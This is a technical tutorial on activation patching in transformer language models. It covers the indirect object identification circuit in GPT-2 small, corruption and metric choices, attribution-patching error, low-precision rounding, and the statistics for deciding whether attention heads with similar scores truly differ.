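# Activation patching when several attention heads show similar effects: telling causal structure from noise

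## What activation patching measures and how heads come to look tied

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the part of the model that produced the activation carries information the answer depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

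Researchers usually want to rank a language model's attention heads, the many small units that work in parallel within it. A short program can patch each head in turn and sort them by effect. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this over many prompt pairs, averages the scores, and takes the top few heads as the ones responsible for a given role in logical reasoning. Such a ranking is easy to interpret when the top few heads score well above the rest, but much harder when the leading heads have nearly equal scores or when slightly rewording a prompt changes their order.

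### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token.

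Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives a weight to each token it can see (it "attends" to the ones with large weights), reads from their streams, and writes to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that the layer's attention output is the sum of what they write, so one can replace a single head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

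Later layers take the sum of earlier outputs as input, so a patch in layer 5 changes what every head from layer 6 onwards receives. The measured effect includes any resulting changes in those heads' outputs, so a head can score highly without acting on the model's output directly.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

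### A task with a known circuit

Much of the work on patching uses GPT-2 small and one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

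They then traced the behaviour to 26 heads and sorted these into seven groups by function. The 26 heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of a model's components proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
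| Induction Heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover Heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
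| Backup Name Mover Heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are knocked out |

The circuit is an imperfect reference. The model keeps 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit is knocked out, and Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Still, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. Because every group in the circuit has at least two heads, it is normal in this model for several heads to do much the same job, and a near-tie can be a correct finding.

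### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs of the model. The prompt pair used here comes from *Attribution Patching* (Nanda), which describes a faster approximation to the same method.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence above, in which John gives the bag, and the researcher saves the output of every head.
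2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The researcher records the model's output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again. This time the program overwrites one head's output with the value saved from the clean run, and the later layers carry on from there.

The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The order of subtraction stays the same in all three runs, even though "Mary" is the wrong answer to the corrupted prompt. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) follows the same rule in models that take images as well as text. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the saved values would be patched into the wrong positions.

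Repeating the patched run for every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt pair, on top of the clean and corrupted ones. Raw changes in logit difference are hard to compare across pairs, because some pairs have a wide gap between clean and corrupted and others a narrow one. The usual remedy is to divide by that gap:

relative effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

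where LD is the logit difference. Suppose that it is 3.0 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head brings the corrupted run up to −1.8. The head has closed 1.2 of a gap of 6.0, a relative effect of 0.20. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Most values lie in between, but nothing in the formula forces them to. A Negative Name Mover Head can score below zero, since restoring it pushes the answer further from "Mary". The same formula turns up well outside grammar: *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to small models that predict a property of elliptic curves.

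The subtraction also cancels fixed biases in the logits. Nanda points out that one such bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total logit difference in that example. This bias is present in all three runs, so it drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. Other quirks of a particular sentence do not cancel as completely, which is one reason to compute the relative effect on many pairs and report the mean.

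A head with a relative effect near zero may still contribute to the answer, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of two prompts, one about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people but misses any part that only establishes that the answer should be a country, since that part behaves identically on both prompts. Similarly, in the IOI pair, a head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit difference.

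### Patching in the other direction

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising is the reverse: the model reads the clean prompt, and the program overwrites one head with its value from the corrupted run. The researcher then measures how much of the clean answer is lost:

relative effect under noising = (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

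If patching a head lowers the clean logit difference from 3.0 to 2.4, the head has an effect of 0.6 / 6.0, or 0.10. The sign convention varies between papers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, subtract the clean run's result from the patched run's, so a helpful head gets a negative score.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two often rank heads differently because a head's effect depends on the state of the other heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both on 1,000 IOI pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The Name Mover Head L9H9 ranked first of the 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising, so a claim that it is the most important head needs to specify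 which of the two was used.

### An invented near-tie

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher patches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by denoising, on 50 IOI prompt pairs, and averages each head's relative effect across the pairs. Heads A, B and C have the largest means, at 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17. Each has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, and every other head has a mean below 0.05.

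The gap between heads A, B and C and the rest looks solid, since each of the three has more than three times the effect of any head outside the group. Their order is doubtful. A leads B by 0.02, a fifth of either head's standard deviation across prompts. If the two effects were independent and normally distributed, B would have the larger effect on about 22 of the 50 pairs.

A spread of that size is realistic. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for single connections between components, one prompt at a time, and found standard deviations that were often close to half the mean. Because they measured connections rather than heads, this figure is only a rough guide to the spread to expect for a head.

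### Symptoms and causes

Leading heads most often look tied because their effects differ only slightly, as with A and B. Exact ties are rarer and often have a simple explanation. Effects of 0.184 and 0.176 both print as 0.18. If the metric is accuracy instead of logit difference, each of the 50 prompts counts as right or wrong, so the score moves in steps of 0.02 and ties are bound to occur. Patches can also tie at exactly zero. The two IOI prompts first differ at the third name ("John" in one, "Mary" in the other), so every head's output at the earlier tokens is the same in both runs and swapping it there changes nothing. Two sizeable effects that agree to six decimal places on a continuous metric are more suspicious, and the first thing to check is whether the program patched the same head twice.

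The remaining symptom is a pattern of effects that changes between similar prompts. Head A has the largest effect on one wording and head B on another, though a human reader would call the task the same. Some of these changes will happen by chance whenever effects vary as much as they do in the invented example, so a change in the top head on a single pair of prompts means very little.

None of these symptoms identifies its own cause, and there are four main candidates.

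Measurement choices are one reason heads look tied. The researcher chooses a metric, a way of corrupting the prompt, a patching direction, and the token positions to patch, and any of these choices can make two heads' measured effects more or less similar. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda changed only the corruption, either swapping in the other name or adding random noise to the token's embedding. They found different sets of heads with the two methods.

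Heads can also look tied because the researcher used too few prompts. The mean over 50 pairs estimates the mean over all the pairs the researcher could have generated, and a different 50 would give slightly different values for A, B and C. Nanda warns that a result from a single prompt pair contains a lot of random noise, and considers even the eight prompts in the accompanying demonstration far fewer than ideal.

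Heads with similar scores may also interact. Patching one head at a time measures each head's effect with all the others left unchanged, so similar scores are compatible with several arrangements. A and B might contribute separately, each might be able to do the whole of a shared job, or one might work only through the other. Either might also be a backup head, which contributes little until another head fails.

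The last possible explanation for the tie is that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the most important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups. Prompts shared many important connections with others in their group but almost none with prompts in the other group. An average over both groups would describe a mixture that the model may never use on any single prompt.

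Adding more prompt pairs reduces only the error from having too few of them. The standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so going from 50 to 5,000 makes it ten times smaller. The estimate converges on what Méloux and colleagues describe as the expected effect over a particular distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. The metric, the corruption and the patching direction are part of how that effect is defined, so with an unsuitable corruption, 5,000 pairs give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

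Adding more pairs also fails to remove a near-tie caused by a mixture of mechanisms. Suppose half of the 50 invented pairs come from one template and half from another. On every pair from the first, A has an effect of 0.30 and B has 0.08. On every pair from the second, A has 0.10 and B has 0.28. The overall means are 0.20 and 0.18, and both standard deviations are 0.10, the same as in the near-tie. But the two heads' effects are far apart on every pair, and there is no noise. Thousands more pairs in the same proportions would give the same misleading averages, whereas splitting the existing 50 by template would reveal the pattern.

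Running more single-head patches cannot show whether heads A and B contribute separately or duplicate each other, because the model never runs with both heads restored. Restoring both should close about 0.38 of the gap if they contribute separately, but might close barely more than 0.20 if they duplicate each other.

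## Fixing the measurement before comparing heads

Before a patching run, the researcher has to decide how to corrupt the prompts, which metric to use, where to patch, how to average over prompts, whether to use a faster approximation, and what number format to run the model in. A head with ten times the effect of every other head will probably rank first whatever the researcher decides. But heads A and B in the invented example differ by only 0.02, and any of these decisions can shift a head's score by more than that.

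### How to corrupt the prompt

There are two common ways to build a corrupted prompt. Token replacement swaps the key word for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "Mary" for the second "John". Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to the key token's embedding, with a spread three times that of the embeddings.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with Gaussian noise on 500 IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Gaussian noise detected none of the Name Mover Heads and two of the S-Inhibition Heads, but it detected a Duplicate Token Head that token replacement missed. Zhang and Nanda also tested the greater-than task, in which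 the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. They reached the same broad conclusion there, and found that Gaussian noise could give very noisy results.

Zhang and Nanda's tentative explanation is that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it normally processes. L0H10 helps with the IOI task, but under noise it appeared to hurt performance. It is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, so the noise may break it. A prompt with a replaced name is still an ordinary IOI sentence, and the Name Mover Heads attend as usual, but to the other name. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended token replacement.

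Later work has given no strong reason to go back to noise corruption. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to decide which heads of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, should keep full attention and which should be replaced with more efficient mechanisms. Citing the problem with noise, they instead replaced each answer with a random one of the same type and token length.

Token replacement still requires choosing which token to replace. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* uses two corruptions for a single decision, which logical rule to apply next. One changes the text of the rule, and the other changes the premise the model just selected. The researchers ranked heads separately for each corruption and treated the results as two different roles.

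A near-tie between heads can also depend on the corruption. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With one type of corruption, it found peak patching effects of 0.228, 0.228 and 0.196 standard deviations for three heads. It notes that patching results depend on the type of corruption and the size of the clean-corrupted gap, so this near-tie may disappear if either changes.

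A researcher can check the ranking by patching the leading heads again with a second, equally defensible corruption. On the IOI task, one run could replace the repeated name with the other name, and the next could use three unrelated names. If head A has the larger effect under one corruption and head B under the other, any claim that one head is more important has to specify the corruption used.

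### Which metric to use

Zhang and Nanda also found that, with token replacement, the logit difference detected both Negative Name Mover Heads, while the probability of the right answer detected only one. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can miss a head that makes the answer worse.

For example, suppose only two names are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3, which gives the right name a probability of 0.047. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 increases this probability to 0.119, a gain of 0.072. A head that lowers the logit difference by 1 reduces it to 0.018, a loss of 0.029. The two effects are equally large in logits, but the increase looks more than twice as large in probability.

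The same distortion can break or create a tie between two helpful heads. Suppose two prompts have corrupted logit differences of −1 and −5. One head adds 1 to the logit difference on each prompt, while another adds nothing on the first and 2 on the second. Both heads have a mean effect of 1 in logits, but their mean effects in probability are 0.121 and 0.020, because raising the logit difference from −1 to 0 changes the probability far more than raising it from −5 to −3.

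*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, reports the same problem. The researchers avoided a normalised version of their patching score because it reacted too strongly to small logit changes where the model had already suppressed the right answer, which made the results noisy. Tan and colleagues add that the logit difference is approximately linear in the residual stream, which is another reason to prefer it. In November 2026, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* used the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation.

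The logit difference can also hide how a head affects the output. It equals the log-probability of the right answer ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"), so a head that raises the first by 1 gets the same score as a head that lowers the second by 1. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and both log-probabilities, each normalised by its own clean-corrupted gap. This can distinguish two heads that tie on the logit difference, and it requires no extra runs because all three numbers come from the same output.

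### Where to patch and what to hold fixed

A head's patching score depends on whether we overwrite its output at every token or only at selected ones. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces* patched heads either at the tokens that differed between the prompts or at the token just before the model's decision. Patching at the differing tokens found heads in earlier layers, which the researchers interpret as reading the relevant facts. Patching just before the decision found heads in later layers, which they interpret as making the decision. Two heads with the same score when patched at every token may therefore have their effects at different tokens.

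When Tan and colleagues patched a head, they froze the output of every later attention layer at its clean value, so the head could influence the answer only through the residual stream and the later MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token separately). This measures the head's direct effect, whereas an ordinary patch measures its total effect.

On IOI, freezing the Name Mover Heads should remove most of the effect of an S-Inhibition Head, because it works through them, while a Name Mover Head should keep most of its own effect. Two such heads with similar total effects are therefore unlikely to have similar direct effects. Changing the direction of patching can also reorder heads, as it did when L9H9 dropped from first place to twelfth.

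### How to average over prompts

The relative effect divides each patching effect by the clean-corrupted gap. With many prompt pairs, the researcher can divide first and then average (the mean of the ratios), or average the effects and the gaps first and then divide (the ratio of the means). The two results can differ widely when some gaps are small, as could happen if two prompt pairs had gaps of 0.1 and 4.

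| | Effect on the pair with gap 0.1 | Effect on the pair with gap 4 | Mean of the ratios | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Head Q | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Head P closes all of the tiny gap and a tenth of the large one, so its ratios are 1.0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.55. Its mean effect is 0.25 and the mean gap is 2.05, which gives a ratio of 0.12. Head Q closes a fifth of both gaps and scores 0.20 either way. P therefore ranks above Q if we average the ratios, but below Q if we divide the mean effect by the mean gap.

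P ranks first because of a prompt pair on which the corruption barely changed the model's answer. An effect of 0.1 logits is small enough to be a quirk of the sentence, but dividing it by a gap of 0.1 gives a perfect score. The gap can also be negative, if the model gives the wrong answer a larger lead on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Dividing by a negative gap makes a helpful effect lower the head's score.

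For ranking heads, the ratio of the means is the better number to report. It equals an average of the per-pair ratios weighted by each pair's gap, so a pair with a tiny gap has little influence. Every head also has the same denominator, so normalising makes the scores easier to read while keeping the heads in order of their mean effects in logits.

However, pairs with large gaps dominate the ratio of the means. If one template produces gaps of 6 and another gaps of 1, the ratio mostly reflects the first template. A researcher who wants every prompt to count equally should use the mean of the ratios, but only after removing pairs with small gaps. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces* does this, dropping every pair with a gap below 0.5. In the earlier example, that rule removes the first pair and leaves P at 0.10 and Q at 0.20.

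The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a pair just above it still has about eight times the influence, per logit of effect, of a pair with a gap of 4. The researcher should set the cutoff before seeing the ranking and state how many pairs it removed. Reporting both averages also helps. They will be nearly equal when all the gaps are similar. If they give different orders for A and B, a plot of each head's effect against the gap will usually show which pairs are responsible.

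### When a fast approximation produces the ranking

Exact patching needs one run of the model per head, which takes little compute for 144 heads but a lot for thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

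The method assumes that the metric changes linearly with a head's output. It measures the slope in the corrupted run and multiplies it by the change that a patch would make. The estimate is wrong if the true relationship is curved. Nanda expected this error to matter little for attention heads, whose outputs are small, and a lot for the whole residual stream.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also reports large errors for some heads. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. A shortlist of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would therefore have left it out.

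They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier fixes dealt with curvature in the patched component, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction measures the whole network's curvature along the direction of the patch. For one head and one prompt pair, it works as follows.

1. Run both prompts and subtract the head's corrupted output from its clean output. The result, δ, is the change that an exact patch would make.
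2. In the corrupted run, compute the gradient g, the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the head's output.
3. Multiply g and δ element by element and add up the products. This sum, g·δ, is the ordinary attribution patching estimate.
4. Differentiate g·δ with respect to the head's output, holding δ fixed. This gives the vector Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). The program never has to build H itself.
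5. Compute the correction c = ½ δ·(Hδ) and add it to the estimate.
6. Compute the reliability score R = |c| / |g·δ|, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate.

If the original estimate is 0.10 and the correction is 0.04, the new estimate is 0.14 and R is 0.4. An R well below 1 suggests that the straight-line estimate was close, while with an R near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. L4H11 had an R of 1.32, and the correction moved it from 27th to 12th, still short of its true rank.

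Computing the correction takes nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching, so Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only to heads with a score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M that included heads and MLP neurons, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had an error that large.

The correction can also overshoot when the patch makes a large change. Zhang and Wang address this by splitting δ into several equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of exact scores.

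| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In the invented example where heads A and B nearly tie, the scores run from about 0 to 0.20, so the gap of 0.02 between A and B is about 10% of the range. An average error of 18% is too large to rank the two heads. The five-step correction might be accurate enough on IOI in GPT-2 small, but none of the three methods is nearly accurate enough on factual recall.

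Other results from 2026 are more favourable to attribution patching. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared it with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, on a task of completing abstract patterns. Attribution patching found 95% of the top 20 heads identified by exact patching, and the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.983. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Most of the model's 5,120 heads probably have effects close to zero, where a tiny error can move a head hundreds of places in the ranking.

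These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Zhang and Wang's IOI test, attribution patching also recovered 19 of the top 20 heads (95%). The missing one was presumably L4H11, the 7th most important. A method can therefore have high overlap and still miss an important head. Overlap also doesn't measure whether the heads within the top 20 are in the right order, which is what matters when two heads have nearly equal effects.

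The approximation's accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots. In one model, GR00T N1.7, their rank correlation was 0.972. In another, π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for one kind of instruction change, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Close agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence that the approximation will work in another.

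Some researchers compute the gradient in both the clean and corrupted runs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found that the top heads were largely the same either way. Agreement is reassuring, but disagreement doesn't necessarily mean either result is wrong, because using the clean-run gradient approximates noising and using the corrupted-run gradient approximates denoising.

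Attribution patching is safest when used as Nanda proposed, to find candidates that are then patched exactly. The candidate list should be much longer than the final list of heads the researcher wants, since a cut at 20 would have excluded L4H11 and a cut at 30 would have kept it. Exact patching of nearly tied heads takes only a few runs per prompt pair, so there is little excuse for keeping their approximate scores.

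### Ties that come from rounding

Researchers often run large models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing few digits. As *FoAViS* (2026) explains, bf16 values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are spaced 2^(e−7) apart. The spacing is 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.5 between 64 and 128.

Suppose that the logits of "Mary" and "John" are both around 20 and that the clean-corrupted gap is 6.0. Patching head A, with a relative effect of 0.20, raises the logit difference by 1.20. Patching head B, with 0.18, raises it by 1.08. These increases differ by 0.12, less than one rounding step of 0.125, so on a single pair both can round to the same score. Averaging over many pairs helps because different pairs round differently, but on small datasets some heads with different effects will still appear tied.

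*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains that logits are especially exposed to rounding error because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between logits, while the error grows with the size of the logits themselves. Pythia-70M is an extreme case, with logits that reach about 1,000. At that size, neighboring bf16 values are up to 8 apart, and rounding loses the order of the tokens. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the model's prediction loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68 in bf16. Keeping the weights in bf16 but doing the arithmetic in fp32, the standard 32-bit format, brought the loss back to 4.56.

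Rounding inside the network adds to the error. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention. They agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit in fp32, but in bf16 the largest discrepancy in any logit averaged 2.08, more than the whole effect of head A. The clean, corrupted and patched runs should therefore use the same attention code and number format.

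While ranking heads, Tan and colleagues found that bf16 could give clearly different heads indistinguishable scores. They computed the scores in fp16 instead, which preserved the ranking. Fp16 also uses 16 bits but rounds about eight times more finely, as long as the values stay within its narrower range.

Some comparisons are reliable even at low precision. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), bf16 rounding accounted for 75–90% of one measured difference between activations, but contrasts between paired conditions remained valid because the same rounding error appeared in both and cancelled. The error may not cancel between two patched runs, since patching A and patching B send different numbers through the later layers.

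Researchers can quickly detect the problem by listing the unrounded logit differences for the tied heads. If the values fall on a grid, such as multiples of 0.125, the number format is limiting their precision. The researcher should then rerun those heads in fp32 on the same prompt pairs, because converting saved bf16 logits to fp32 does not recover the lost digits. If a tie disappears in the rerun, it came from rounding; otherwise, it needs another explanation.

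### Settling the choices in advance

Low-precision arithmetic and attribution patching introduce errors into a quantity the researcher has already defined, and the researcher can remove those errors by using fp32 arithmetic and exact patching. The corruption, metric, token positions and averaging method define the quantity itself, so computing it more carefully doesn't help the researcher choose among them.

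Choosing between two corruptions, two metrics and two ways of averaging already gives eight possible rankings. With heads as close as A and B, A will probably come first in some rankings and B in others. A researcher who looks at all eight and publishes one can support almost any claim about which head ranks first. Whole circuits are also known to change with such settings.

Researchers should write down these choices, with a reason for each, before running the comparison, or else show the ranking under every reasonable option. Reasonable options exclude those with a known fault, such as a corruption that makes a helpful head look harmful. If A leads under every remaining option, the order does not depend on these measurement choices, though it may still depend on which prompts happened to be in the dataset. If the order changes, the researcher should report which choice changes it and treat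 A and B as tied.

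## Estimating the uncertainty of the gap between two heads

Even with the measurement fixed, head B might show a larger effect than head A on a different set of 50 prompt pairs. To estimate how likely that is, the researcher needs the uncertainty of the gap between the two effects. This uncertainty depends on how the effects vary together from prompt to prompt, so it cannot be calculated from separate error bars on A and B alone.

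### Where the noise comes from

Patching one head on one prompt pair gives the same logit difference every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Agreement among 100 repeats is therefore no evidence that the value is typical.

The noise comes from which prompts are in the dataset. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions the same way, as random draws from a larger unseen population. Benchmark scores also vary because the model samples its answers, and Miller recommends removing this noise by scoring next-token probabilities where possible. Patching avoids it too, because the logit difference is computed directly from the model's logits, without sampling.

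Some corruptions are random, such as those that pick the replacement name at random or add Gaussian noise, so the effect measured on a single clean prompt varies from one draw to the next. Averaging over several corruptions of each clean prompt reduces this noise, but each prompt's average still counts as one observation.

### From one head to the gap between two

Suppose the researcher patches head A on n independent prompt pairs, and that its effect has variance σ² across pairs. The sum of the n effects has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance σ²/n. Its square root is the standard error, which the researcher estimates from the sample standard deviation s:

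SE(A) = s_A / √n

In the invented example, the standard error of each head's mean effect is 0.10/√50, or about 0.014. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, so A's runs from 0.172 to 0.228 and B's from 0.152 to 0.208.

For the gap, the researcher subtracts B's effect from A's on each prompt pair and treats the 50 differences as a single list. Their mean is still 0.02, but their standard error takes account of what the two heads have in common:

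SE(A − B) = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / √n

Here r is the correlation between the two heads' effects across prompts. If A and B tend to have large effects on the same prompts, r is positive and the subtraction cancels much of the variation. The table shows how much r matters when both standard deviations are 0.10. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to reliably detect a true gap of 0.02, using a calculation explained below.

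| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the differences | Standard error with 50 prompts | 95% interval for the gap | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.173 | 0.024 | −0.028 to 0.068 | 590 |
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.020 | −0.019 to 0.059 | 390 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.002 to 0.038 | 80 |

Each head's mean and standard deviation are the same in every row, so a bar chart would look identical in all three cases. Yet the gap is more than two standard errors wide when r is 0.8, and less than one when r is −0.5. If a paper reports only means and error bars, readers can't work out the uncertainty of the gap, because it also depends on r.

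A strongly negative correlation may also mean that the dataset mixes different kinds of prompt. In the earlier example with two templates, the correlation is −1, and detecting the overall gap of 0.02 would take nearly 800 prompts. It makes sense to look for subgroups before collecting that much data.

### Why overlapping error bars are the wrong test

A common shortcut is to call two heads tied if their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for A and B overlap along almost two thirds of their length, so they count as tied under this rule whatever the correlation. This is wrong for r = 0.8, where the interval for the gap excludes zero.

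Two means can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, including when they come from separate samples. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, gives the example of two independent results with error bars of ±1.0 each. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error bar on the difference is ±1.41 rather than ±2.0. Two results 1.5 apart would therefore differ significantly, although their bars overlap. When Nicholls showed scientists a chart of this kind in informal polls, a large majority misread it.

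Better rules of thumb exist for independent samples. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap approximates a test at the 5% level. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives the rule that two means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. Neither rule suits two heads patched on the same prompts, because neither accounts for r.

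Nicholls also shows how much information the shared items can add. Suppose method A averages 5.0 and method B 4.0 over ten test systems, again with error bars of ±1.0. From the error bars alone, the result looks inconclusive. But if A scored higher on all ten systems, that would be as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

The same count works for attention heads. With 50 independent prompts, A must have the larger effect on at least 33 to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the invented example, A would have the larger effect on only about 28 if the two heads' effects were uncorrelated. The count doesn't include the size of each difference, so it can miss a gap that the paired standard error would detect.

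Confidence intervals that don't overlap are still good evidence that two heads' effects differ. The standard error of the gap can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so the difference is significant however the effects are correlated. The paired calculation is necessary only when the intervals overlap.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that one error bar per model is not, in general, enough to judge every comparison on a leaderboard. The same applies to one error bar per head on a chart of 144 heads. For the few heads near the top, the researcher should report each pairwise gap with its own interval, corrected for multiple comparisons if there are many pairs.

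### How many prompts a small gap needs

The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the true gap is as large as assumed, the test will detect it in 80% of datasets, and that if there is no gap, the test will report one in only 5%. To be significant, the estimated gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of estimates to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives Miller's sample-size formula, here without the term for randomness in the answers:

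n = (2.80 × standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

With uncorrelated effects, the required number of prompts is (2.80 × 0.141 / 0.02)², or about 390. The original 50 prompts would have detected a true gap of 0.02 only about 17% of the time, so a non-significant result from them is weak evidence against a gap of that size. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so separating B from C, which are only 0.01 apart, would take about 1,570 prompts under the same assumptions.

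The observed gap between two heads is a poor basis for choosing the number of prompts, n, because it includes noise. It's better to decide the smallest gap that would matter for the conclusion, estimate the standard deviation of the differences from a pilot run, and calculate n from those two values. With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to be worth explaining.

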